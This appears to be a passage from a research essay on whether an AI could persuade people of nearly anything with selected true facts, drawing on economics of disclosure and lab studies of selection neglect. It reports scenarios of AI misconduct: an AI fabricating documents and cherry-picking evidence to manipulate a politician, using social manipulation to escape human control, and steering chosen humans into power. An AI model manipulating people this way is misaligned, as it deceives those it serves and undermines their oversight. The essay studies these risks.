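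Today's AI systems persuade people with hardly any use of forecasts of this kind, so a predictor would have to succeed by a different method. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage over expert humans to the amount of information it can deliver quickly. Clark, in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, reports that the AI led coached elite debaters by 4.1 points, and that the lead disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that tailoring messages to the individual increased persuasion less than better training and prompting did.

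### Why people would trust a useful AI

The predictor would foresee the client's suspicions along with her other reactions, so it could avoid remarks that would arouse them. Its claims, like the pension adviser's, would pass her plausibility check. If she considered whether to trust it, she would find that it had been right before.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a LessWrong post from around January 2026, argues that a persuasive AI would be more like the best adviser people had ever had than like a salesman, and that they would have every reason to trust it. In the post's main example, a politician dismisses an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI spends hours helping to rescue the situation. Later it tells the politician that a longtime adviser is secretly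 undermining him or her. The politician has no special reason to doubt this, because the AI has said many surprising things that turned out to be true. Other sources agree, but they all trace back to the same AI. Politicians who check everything will also work more slowly than rivals who don't.

The AI in this story fabricates a think tank report and some of the emails from constituents. But the post suggests that an AI might not need to lie, because it could highlight some of the evidence and ignore the rest. The author admits to not having argued for this very strongly. Still, much of the story would work without the lies. The AI could truthfully say that the adviser had been away a lot that week. It could list the adviser's four worst forecasts and leave out 40 good ones. When the politician asked for the other side, it could offer the weakest of the true points in the adviser's favour.

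One commenter doubted that such an AI would have much more influence than today's technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field without being extremely persuasive. The author replied that the AI would also summarise documents and conversations for the politician, so it would control much of the information needed to check its advice. The commenter agreed that people would be tempted to defer to an AI that capable, but thought it odd to call this persuasion.

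If the politician defers to the AI, a lying AI can state a false conclusion and the politician will believe it. A truthful AI can't state a false conclusion, so it has to persuade the politician by supplying facts and relying on the politician to draw the conclusion from them. The AI's record of accuracy is a reason to accept those facts, but it isn't a reason to accept the inference.

### Listeners who refuse to follow arguments

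In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, and finding him obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, several of them nearly as convincing as Velikovsky, who all contradicted each other. For example, Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that false arguments about ancient history sounded as good as true ones, so a convincing argument was no evidence, and it was sensible to ignore the arguments and believe the professors.

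Alexander thinks that politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking partners could argue the average uneducated person "into anything" if that person believed every argument they couldn't answer. This is close to the claim about the predictor, although Alexander is concerned with convincing but false arguments, not selected truths. But Alexander thinks most people have learned not to accept every argument they can't answer, and refuse to let anyone convince them of a belief that sounds weird.

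If someone refuses in this way, none of the 8 × 10²² sequences has any effect on her. A predictor could foresee the refusal and still have no way around it. However, this defence works only against conclusions that sound weird, and moving a pension doesn't sound weird. It also keeps out true beliefs that sound weird, and Alexander points out that in some circles these include the belief that astrology doesn't work.

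*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, describes a similar problem across a whole society. The paper predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and calls it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. Once persuasive AI-written arguments were common, people would lose much of their justification for beliefs they formed by listening to arguments. A predictor that told only the truth would cause the same problem if it could make an equally convincing case for either side.

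### How much of the case depends on lying

People expected superhuman persuasion before today's chatbots existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take over the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary, such an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage people to do what it wanted. Bostrom defines these powers relative to other agents, so an AI could have this one by being much better at manipulation than anyone else, even if most people still resisted.

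Bostrom's AI is trying to escape, so it has no reason to restrict itself to true statements. The LessWrong post about the politician assumes an AI that lies, the Philosophy & Technology paper assumes one that is not reliably truthful, and Alexander worries about bad arguments. Only Yudkowsky starts with a speaker who is not allowed to lie, and he denies that such a speaker could convince a careful reasoner of whatever the speaker likes. Together these sources make a much better case for worrying about persuasive AI in general than for the claim that true statements would be enough to convince people of nearly anything.

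### The best sequence may not be good enough

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A search can find the most effective sequence available, but that sequence may still fail to convince the listener.

Suppose a predictor tries to convince the pension client that her former employer never existed, which she considers a one-in-a-million possibility. Suppose also, generously, that it can find strange but true facts, such as a gap in the company's records, and that each doubles the odds in her mind and none does more. Ten such facts would raise the odds by a factor of 1,024, to about one in a thousand. She still wouldn't believe it, and no other sequence of ten facts would do better. It would take 20 such facts to reach even odds, and there may not be that many.

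Searching through more sequences also brings diminishing returns. Suppose an average sequence would raise the client's support for the transfer by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and the effects of different sequences follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of them between 1 and 5 points. If the effects were independent, the best of 1,000 sequences would raise her support by about 9.5 points, and the best of all 8 × 10²² by about 23. Searching through nearly 10²⁰ times as many sequences would multiply the effect by less than two and a half.

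Real sequences share many facts, so their effects wouldn't be independent, and the best one would probably move her by less than 23 points. Forecasting errors would reduce the effect further, because the predictor would sometimes choose a sequence whose effect it had overestimated. If the errors were typically as large as the real differences between sequences, the predictor would still move her by about 17 points.

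The bell curve is an assumption, though, and the dispute depends heavily on whether it is right. A few sequences might affect this client far more than all the others, perhaps because they remind her of how her father lost his savings. An experiment that tried a few hundred messages would almost certainly miss them, while a good enough predictor would find them. If most people have such rare weaknesses, and true facts can exploit them, then the limits on persuasion are much higher than experiments suggest. But the huge number of possible sequences doesn't show that such weaknesses exist.

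### Strong and weak versions of the claim

The strong claim is that a predictor could convince any person of any conclusion. Even people who are very worried about AI persuasion may reject this. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* predicts that a powerful AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning against a loyal adviser, but not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

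On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called trevor1 suggested that some combination of about 50 to 200 words would convince more than 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important, and that a superintelligence could write it. Others replied that this was too short to explain complex ideas and give evidence for them. One commenter thought the most influential tweets were already nearly as influential as a message sent to everybody could be, but that messages written for each individual could have extreme effects, even driving people to suicide. Another answered that a computer has only finite time to search and an imperfect model of its target. That user was sure an AI could sell them a $50 product, but couldn't imagine it getting them to attack someone they loved. In the end trevor1 largely gave up the claim, accepting that millions of people already compete to write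 persuasive short messages.

*slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI wouldn't need to convince most people. It could support many ambitious humans at once, drop the ones who failed and help the others into power. The post points out that Lenin failed for years before war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could wait too. It could also focus on the heads of AI companies, who already tend to expect good things from AI. A persuader that can choose its listeners needs only a few people who can be persuaded of a lot, so the average person's resistance offers little protection.

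The four premises support the claim that a predictor could persuade most people on many open questions. There are true facts on both sides of questions such as whether to move a pension, whether a colleague is loyal and whether a new tax will help the poor, and few people know most of those facts. People also respond to different kinds of persuader, so a predictor that could adapt its manner to each listener should persuade more people than any one human could. The strong claim needs a further premise, that for every person and every conclusion some sequence of true facts would be convincing. The example of the vanished employer gives a reason to doubt that premise.

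### Limited time, rival informants and unwelcome facts

The limit on attention is tightest in a single conversation. After hearing ten facts, the client was still nowhere near believing that her employer had never existed, but an assistant she consulted every day could mention 20 in a month without seeming to argue for anything. She would also have many more chances to hear from other people in that time.

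Courts rely on hearing from rival sides. Yudkowsky explains in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* that the prosecution and the defence each have a motive to present what the other would hide, so the court should end up seeing all the evidence. Two clever people arguing opposite sides are therefore almost as useful as one honest inquirer, at least when there are only two possible answers. Many real questions have more than two, and nobody may be arguing for the right one.

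The LessWrong post about the politician raises other doubts about relying on rival AIs. They might collude, or might never see each other's advice. If they did argue in front of the politician, he or she might stop trusting both, pick a favourite, or dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake. The philosopher Robin McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, worries that persuasive AI will let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", leaving people with fewer independent rivals to hear. More optimistically, *slightly super persuasion will do* reports a friend's view that people, unlike software, adapt to new tricks and push back. But a rival can push back against a truthful predictor only if it knows which facts are missing and reaches the client before she signs.

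Sometimes nearly all the facts count against the claim a predictor is arguing for. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, points out that for many false claims, a clever arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case. A predictor has extraordinary resources for choosing facts, but it can only choose from facts that exist. If it has to tell the truth, it also can't make up the facts it needs. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects that other persuaders will do so when they can't find them, and that people will then trust language models less.

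The client can also ask about things the predictor hasn't mentioned. If she asks whether she will still have a guaranteed income, a truthful predictor has to say no, avoid the question or refuse to answer, and any of these might alert her. Since the predictor would try to keep her from asking, she would be safer asking every financial adviser the same question at the start of the meeting, before the adviser could say anything to put it out of her mind.

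## What logic allows a truthful persuader to achieve

If the pension client asks whether the new plan guarantees an income and the adviser changes the subject, the client can guess that the answer is no. Since about 1980, economists have worked out how far such guesses protect a listener from a speaker who can hide facts but can't lie, and in the simplest case the protection is complete.

### Why hiding facts can fail

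Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether buyers need a law requiring sellers to disclose facts when lying is already illegal. In one example, a seller offers closed boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can print the number on it, print something vaguer but true, or leave it blank. The buyer can count the apples later at no cost.

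Suppose all numbers are equally common, and buyers at first treat a blank box as an average one and pay for 50 apples. Sellers with more than 50 earn more by printing the number, so they print it. The remaining blank boxes hold 0 to 50 apples, so buyers will now pay for only 25. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples then print their numbers too, the average blank box falls to about 12, and so on until only empty boxes are blank. Vague labels fail for the same reason. "At least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have printed "at least seven". Economists call this process unravelling.

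Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same thing about a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one but not misreport it. The buyer assumes the salesman withholds only very bad news, so the salesman can do no better than report everything.

If clients treated whatever a pension adviser left out as bad news, a ban on lying would be enough, and the FCA wouldn't need to forbid firms to omit important warnings. Grossman's result doesn't depend on the seller's reputation. He deliberately assumed a single seller who will never deal with the buyer again, because that seller has the most to gain by misleading.

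### The assumptions behind unravelling

Unravelling depends on five assumptions, and ordinary conversations often break them.

1. The listener can check the facts. Apples are easy to count, but nobody can verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Grossman argued that a warranty can sometimes do the same job, because buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unravelling can also fail when facts are only partly verifiable, so that some speakers with good news can't prove that they differ from speakers with worse news.
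2. Telling costs nothing. If it takes money or time, a speaker with fairly good news may not bother, and silence no longer means the worst.
3. The speaker gains by proving good news. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, point out that a shopper who proved exactly how much she valued a product would gain nothing, because a monopoly seller would then charge her that much. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) shows that a speaker may also hold facts back when the listener has only a few options, such as buying nothing, buying a product or buying it with an add-on. Slightly better news may not change which one she picks.
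4. The listener knows which facts the speaker has.
5. The listener works out what silence means.

### When the listener doesn't know what the speaker knows

Suppose that only half the apple sellers have counted their apples, and that buyers can't tell which half. A blank box may now come from a seller who doesn't know what is in it. Sellers who have counted fewer than about 41 apples can therefore leave their boxes blank, and buyers will pay for about 41 apples, which is the true average for blank boxes. Even a seller with an empty box is paid this amount. If 90% of sellers have counted, those with fewer than about 24 apples will still keep quiet.

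The economist Ronald Dye introduced models of this kind in 1985. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), later work also finds that unravelling fails when listeners are unsure how much evidence a speaker has and the speaker can't prove they have no more. Milgrom had anticipated this problem. The 1981 proof assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which people can almost never do.

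*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a version of this problem in which a drug company runs one public trial and can then run others privately and hide the results. If doctors know that the company can run at most three more trials, it can prove that it is hiding nothing by running and publishing all three, even if they are uninformative. If doctors don't know the maximum, the company can't prove that it has published everything. Because doctors discount its good results, the company may end up worse off than if it could commit to hiding nothing. Their suspicion has some basis, since the paper cites a finding that only about 41% of 4,209 trials reported their results to the American regulator within the one-year legal limit.

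An AI system could less plausibly claim ignorance than a human adviser could. If an adviser didn't mention that a pension transfer was irreversible, his client might believe he had forgotten. She would have less reason to believe this of a system trained on much of what people have published. But she can draw a conclusion from the silence only if she knows there is a question to ask. The apple buyer knows that every box contains some number of apples, while the pension client may never have heard that some transfers are irreversible.

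### The prosecutor and the judge

A persuader can steer even a listener who understands the persuader's motives perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must by law report the full outcome of any investigation, but can choose what to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run.

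With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. An incriminated defendant therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

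The judge is acting reasonably. If she acquitted everyone, she would decide 70 cases in 100 correctly. With the investigation, she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, which is also 70 correct decisions. The prosecutor gains 60 convictions, while the judge's accuracy stays the same.

This works because the judge can only convict or acquit. Evidence that lowers her belief in guilt from 30% to zero does not hurt the prosecutor, since the judge would have acquitted anyway. The pension client is in the same position if she thinks there is a 30% chance that a transfer would suit her and will sign if that chance rises to 50%. An adviser who gave a favourable report to every client the transfer suited, and to three in seven of the others, could get 60% of such clients to sign even if they all knew about this practice.

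The prosecutor in this example chooses an investigation before knowing the result, whereas most persuaders look at the facts first and then decide what to say. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that persuaders who see the facts first can't gain more from such a listener than the prosecutor can, so 60% is a ceiling for both.

### How often a persuader can succeed

A basic rule of probability limits how far a truthful persuader can steer someone. A person who revises her beliefs correctly can't expect a conversation to make her more or less confident in a claim. If she expected to be more confident afterwards, she should be more confident already. The average of the confidence levels she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, must therefore equal the confidence she starts with.

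Let *p* be her starting belief, *t* the belief the persuader wants her to reach, and *q* the chance that she ends up at *t* or higher. Even if her belief falls to zero in every other case, her average final belief is at least *q* × *t*. Since this average equals *p*,

*q* × *t* ≤ *p*, and so *q* ≤ *p* / *t*

For the judge, this gives 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. A persuader can take someone from 1% to 90% at most 0.01 / 0.9 of the time, or about 1.1%. Spreading the persuasion over a year doesn't raise the limit, because the same calculation applies if we treat the conversation as finished once she first reaches *t*.

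These figures average over the cases where the claim is true and those where it is false, weighted by the listener's starting belief. If that belief is badly wrong, she may change her mind much more often. For example, someone may think there is only a 1% chance that her boiler leaks carbon monoxide, when in fact half of all boilers like hers do. A reliable detector will correctly convince half of the people in her position that their boilers leak.

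The limit is stricter for false claims. The chance of convincing a listener of a false claim is at most her starting odds divided by the odds she must reach. If she starts at 1% confidence and must reach 90%, her odds must rise from 1:99 to 9:1, so a persuader can succeed at most once in 891 attempts.

| Starting belief | Belief to reach | Most often she can reach it | Most often if the claim is false |
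|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 50% | 0.0002% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 62% | 16% | 7% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 40% | 50% | 80% | 67% |

The pension client thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that her former employer had never existed. If she reasons like the judge, even a perfect predictor has almost no chance of getting her to believe it. But on questions where she is already close to changing her mind, a persuader can usually convince her, even of a false claim.

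All this assumes that the listener knows the selection rule, meaning what the persuader would have told her in each possible situation. The judge knows that the evidence will implicate three in seven innocent defendants. A person talking to a predictor would need to know its goal, which facts it could choose from and how well it could forecast her reactions. If she doesn't, the limits in the table may not hold.

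### Eight studies out of twenty

Suppose a company has run 20 studies of a drug. Each study comes out favourable with probability 0.7 if the drug works and 0.5 if it doesn't. The company can show a doctor at most eight studies, and it shows her eight favourable ones whenever it has that many. She initially thinks there is a 10% chance the drug works, or odds of 1 to 9.

If she is naive, she treats the eight studies as if nobody had chosen them. Each one multiplies her odds by 0.7 / 0.5, or 1.4, so her new odds are

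(1/9) × 1.4⁸ ≈ 1.64

which is a belief of about 62%.

If she knows that the company chose which studies to show her, she takes into account that it would have had eight favourable ones 99.9% of the time if the drug works and 86.8% of the time if it doesn't. Her odds therefore rise by a factor of only 0.999 / 0.868, or about 1.15, and her belief that the drug works goes from 10% to about 11%.

Given the doctor's starting belief, the company will have eight favourable studies to show about 88% of the time. In those cases it can raise a naive doctor's belief from 10% to 62%, while no persuader could do this to an aware doctor more than 16% of the time. If the naive doctor also doesn't change her belief when the company stays silent, her average belief rises from 10% to 56%, which can't happen to someone who revises her beliefs correctly.

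With enough studies and enough room to present them, a company could convince a naive doctor of almost anything about the drug. Raising her confidence that the drug works from 1% to 90% would take 21 favourable studies. A company that ran 60 studies of a useless drug would get at least 21 favourable ones about 99% of the time.

Milgrom analysed a similar case, in which a buyer can take in only a few pieces of the salesman's data. The salesman shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. The buyer's limited capacity gives the salesman an innocent reason to leave data out. If the drug company could have presented all 20 studies and still showed only eight, an aware doctor would conclude that the other 12 were unfavourable, and her belief would fall below half a percent.

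### When another persuader answers

A naive listener can be safe if someone else corrects her. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed that rival persuaders will do this if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose the rivals all know the facts and, whenever the listener is about to decide wrongly, at least one would rather she knew the truth. That rival will show her what is missing. She needn't be suspicious or know what anybody wants. However, a competitor can't show the doctor the drug company's unfavourable studies if the company has never let anyone see them.

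Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that competition among persuaders can increase or reduce the information they reveal. They also identified the condition under which rivals are sure to reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Roughly, each rival must be able to supply any missing information without help from the others. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) studies similar sellers who compete for one buyer by revealing the quality of what they offer. Each seller reveals more as the number of sellers grows, and they approach full disclosure as that number becomes very large.

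Giving both sides equal time can mislead a naive listener even if both tell the truth. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which two advocates each hold a large set of measurements of the same quantity. One measurement in five is a 9 and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants the listener to believe the quantity is high and shows only 9s, while the other shows only 4s. If they show equally many, a listener who averages what she sees will estimate 6.5.

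Cao and Sun's remedy is to assign each measurement a separate slot before anyone knows the results, and to leave the slot empty if the advocate holding that measurement withholds it. The first advocate then fills a fifth of the slots and the second fills four-fifths, so the listener's average is about 5 even though she doesn't correct for selection. Few real debates work this way. If two rival AI assistants each had ten minutes with the pension client, either could fill all ten with its best points, however rare they were.

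### Supplying the interpretation instead of the facts

A persuader may not need to hide any facts. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who influence people by telling them how to interpret the facts. In one example, an investor knows that a founder's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. If she initially considers every success rate equally likely and treats all five companies alike, she should give the next one a 57% chance of succeeding. A persuader tells her that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Counting only those three raises her estimate to 80%.

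This story also explains the record better. The sequence of two failures and three successes has a probability of 8.3% under the story and 1.7% under the investor's original view. If she prefers whichever account makes the known facts less surprising, she will accept the persuader's story even if her original view was correct. Requiring the persuader to disclose more facts wouldn't help her, because she already has them all. A rule against false claims might not help much either. A fact-checker would struggle to prove that nothing changed after the second failure, and the persuader could instead ask her which companies are the best evidence about the founder today.

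Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that such stories can still raise a person's belief only so far. The maximum is her starting belief divided by the probability of the known facts under her own view. Suppose Pat thinks that 20% of managed funds are good and that a fund had a 35% chance of high returns last year. If a fund did have high returns, no story about them can make Pat more than 0.2 / 0.35, or 57%, sure that it is good. A broker could say that only good funds get high returns, but then the chance of high returns would be at most 20%, so Pat's own view explains them better.

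The more surprising the facts are given what the listener already believes, the further a truthful persuader can move her. Any exact sequence of events in a long and messy record is very improbable, so the persuader has more freedom to interpret it. With decades of ambiguous paperwork and a listener willing to consider any story about it, a persuader could in principle convince her that her employer had never existed. Facts that allow only one reading reduce this freedom, and with enough of them, no story can move her far from the truth.

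Competition between storytellers protects a listener less than competition between people who supply facts. Each storyteller needs a story that fits the facts better than the others, and the best-fitting stories make past events look inevitable. If those events were bound to happen anyway, they give the listener no reason to change her mind. Competing stories therefore tend to leave people believing what they believed before, even when the facts should have changed their minds.

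Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that a persuader facing a varied audience does better with private messages fitted to each person than with one public message, which would favour a predictor. But fitted messages needn't harm the people who receive them. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, study firms and campaigns that use personal data to choose which facts to show each person, and find that both sides can benefit. The result depends partly on the amount of competition and on whether people are wary of the data collection.

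### How much suspicion is enough

The aware doctor in the drug example knew that there were 20 studies and exactly how the company chose among them, but she could do nearly as well knowing much less. Suppose she thinks the company probably ran only eight studies, but allows a 10% chance that it ran 20 and showed her the best eight. Eight favourable studies then raise her belief from 10% to 16%, instead of 62%. If she allows only a 1% chance of selection, her belief rises to 37%.

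A little suspicion has a large effect because the results are so good. If the drug were useless, all eight studies would come out favourable only once in 256 times, so selection soon becomes the better explanation even if it seemed unlikely at first. She would doubt an honest company just as much if it had run only eight studies and all eight were favourable.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners, like the investor in their example, lack this suspicion and don't allow for the persuader's freedom to choose a story after seeing the facts. They note that even social scientists find this kind of correction difficult. The same eight true studies can leave one doctor at 11% and another at 62%, depending only on how much each allows for selection. How far true statements can steer people therefore depends on how much real listeners allow for it, which economists and psychologists have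 tested in the laboratory.

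## Whether people notice that true information has been selected

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) turned Grossman's apple market into a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender learned a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high guesses. If receivers reasoned like Grossman's buyers, they would guess 1 when the sender said nothing, so every sender with a higher number would report it.

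Senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence. If senders hide only 1s and 2s, which are equally common, the average hidden number is 1.5, so a receiver who guesses 2.5 makes silence profitable for senders with either number. Senders seemed to understand this, since their beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs.

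The receivers knew that the sender had seen the number and which way the sender wanted them to err. When the sender withheld the number, many still erred that way unless they had repeated feedback.

### One side of a lawsuit

People also make this mistake when they are told that they have heard only one side. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short accounts of legal disputes. In one, a union representative called Thornton visited a drugstore, and the manager told him to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. The union's contract allowed this restriction, but the store had never enforced it. Thornton refused to comply, the police took him away in handcuffs, and he sued for false arrest.

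All the students read these background facts. Some then read only Thornton's arguments, some read only the store's, and others read both. The arguments added no new facts and were easy to predict from the background. Each student estimated how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff. The instructions repeatedly reminded students who had read only one side that the jurors had read both.

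Across six cases, students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Students who had read both predicted 11.3. When actors delivered longer arguments on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from 2.8 votes to nearly 5.

Hearing one side also made people slightly more confident, because it gave them a consistent story. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. The range was 10.4 votes wide on average for students who heard one side and 11.1 for students who heard both. The one-sided predictions were no more accurate, and often less accurate. Yet when Brenner and colleagues asked another group, 60% said they would be more confident after seeing both sides.

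Before making their predictions, some students rated whether the missing arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This simple step cut the gap between the two sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker, so the main mistake had been failing to think about them.

The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, and small when the jurors nearly all agreed. A truthful persuader should therefore gain most from selecting what to present when each side has a good case. This fits the weaker claim about the predictor, that it could persuade most people on many open questions, better than the claim that it could convince anyone of anything.

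### Numbers that never appeared on the screen

The students in the lawsuit experiments had to imagine the missing arguments. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people do better when they can work out what is missing with simple arithmetic. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, each equally likely, and participants earned money for estimating their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to show at least three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

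In one round the first number was 150, so most people guessed that the average was above 100. The computer then showed them 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, where the possible numbers average 70, so the best estimate was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Someone who averaged only the four visible numbers would answer 130. The median answer was 120. In a control group, the computer filled the gaps with 70s, which gave people the same information in visible form, and the median answer was 110.

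Few people consistently made half the necessary correction, although the median would also be 120 if everyone had. Enke could identify a stable method for about half the participants, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers entirely. An average persuasive effect could come from the same kind of split, with selection barely influencing some listeners while others have almost no defence against it.

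Those who ignored the missing numbers could mostly have done the sum. When Enke asked directly for the average of numbers drawn from above or below 100, almost 80% of participants got it right. Three further experiments suggest that many simply didn't think of the missing numbers:

- Enke removed the selection by having the computer choose at random which numbers to show. Many people still averaged only the visible ones, though they knew what the others should average.
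- Enke made the visible numbers harder to add up without making the missing ones harder to infer. One group might see 130 four times, while another saw 150, 104, 148 and 114, and in both groups any missing number had to be 70. The group with the awkward numbers took longer and neglected the missing ones more.
- Enke added a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers that the computer didn't show. On a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means complete neglect, the median fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and the average from 0.5 to 0.3.

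Some people still made the mistake after the hint, so some probably also struggled with the logic of selection. Enke expects correcting for selection to be much harder outside the laboratory, where nobody explains the selection rule.

### Funds and investors

Fund companies also select which of their funds to advertise. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that the median performance rank of advertised funds was between the 79th and 100th percentile. Like the drug company with 20 studies, a company with many funds will usually have a few good ones to show.

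Koehler and Mercer found that both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised results as typical unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. The professionals presumably knew that companies don't advertise their worst funds, so experience alone didn't make them apply that knowledge. As in the other experiments, a simple cue about the missing results reduced the error.

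Selection can mislead people even if nobody intends it. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) ran an investment game in which people could learn from the outcomes of others' investments, and found strong selection neglect. The error was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. Skilled investors turn down bad projects, so the projects that others can observe do unusually well, and a beginner who copies these investors without having their judgement will be too optimistic.

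### A direct question and an evasive answer

If the pension client asks directly about her income, an evasive answer should alert her. Rogers and colleagues tested how well direct questions work in a face-to-face negotiation.

In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a plot of land worth $36 million to $44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. The buyers, whom the researchers had secretly trained, played the head of a company that built housing but planned to use this plot commercially. The researchers told the sellers to ask whether the buyer planned commercial development. Some buyers told the truth, and others lied that they would build housing. The rest paltered, avoiding stating their plans and saying, for example, "We have only ever developed residential property before".

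| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Trust before exposure (1–7) | Honesty rating after exposure (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 4.67 | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 5.05 | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 4.82 | 2.32 |

The palter, a true but evasive answer, worked about as well as the lie, with no significant difference in the sellers' beliefs or prices. Sellers earned real money for a higher price. Under the payment rule, the average price they demanded after a palter would have earned them about $7.60, compared with $9.40 after a truthful answer. They knew that the buyer wanted to pay less and which fact mattered, yet hardly any of them took the evasion as a bad sign.

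Sellers also trusted a buyer who had paltered (misled them with true statements) as much as one who had told the truth, until the researchers gave them an envelope revealing the buyer's real plan. Sellers then rated the palterers about half as honest as the truth-tellers, and not significantly more honest than the liars. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to negotiate with the same person again fell by 2.1 points after either kind of deception and by 0.3 after the truth. In an online experiment, 155 people who only imagined the negotiation also judged an exposed palter about as harshly as a lie.

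In these experiments people punished palters about as severely as lies, but they almost never noticed a palter until someone else exposed it. A palterer who expects to stay undetected therefore has little to fear from the vigilance that Sperber credits with keeping speakers honest.

Speakers also find paltering more acceptable than lying. In another experiment by Rogers and colleagues, people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. When the choice was between admitting the problem and lying, 55% lied. When the choice was between admitting the problem and making a true but misleading remark about how well the car had started in cold weather, 71% chose the remark, even though it gave them a lower chance of a sale. People judge palters more harshly when the speaker is answering a direct question than when the speaker volunteers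 them, but speakers consider their own palters more ethical than their targets do.

Harvard found that one of the five authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data for this paper, three of the other authors say that Gino helped collect data only for a survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. None of the results described here comes from that survey. But the negotiation experiment was small, and its buyers had rehearsed their evasions.

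### Children who catch an incomplete teacher

Even young children can judge a speaker less favorably for leaving out information. In *Sins of Omission* (2014), Hyowon Gweon and colleagues let six- and seven-year-olds find out everything a toy could do. The children then watched a teacher show another learner just one function. They rated the teacher lower when the toy had several functions than when it had only the one shown. The demonstration was the same in both cases, so the children were judging what the teacher had left out.

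In a second experiment, a teacher showed six-year-olds one function of a new toy. Children whose teacher had left out some functions of an earlier toy explored the new one more widely than children whose teacher had shown everything. The first group suspected that the new toy did more than the teacher had shown, though they didn't know what else it could do.

This is good evidence that people can be vigilant about omissions from an early age. But the children could tell that the first demonstration was incomplete because they knew more about the toy than the teacher had shown. The land sellers had no such knowledge until they opened the envelope. People may search for what else is missing once they have caught a speaker leaving things out, but they first need some way to detect an omission.

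### Arguments that are too weak

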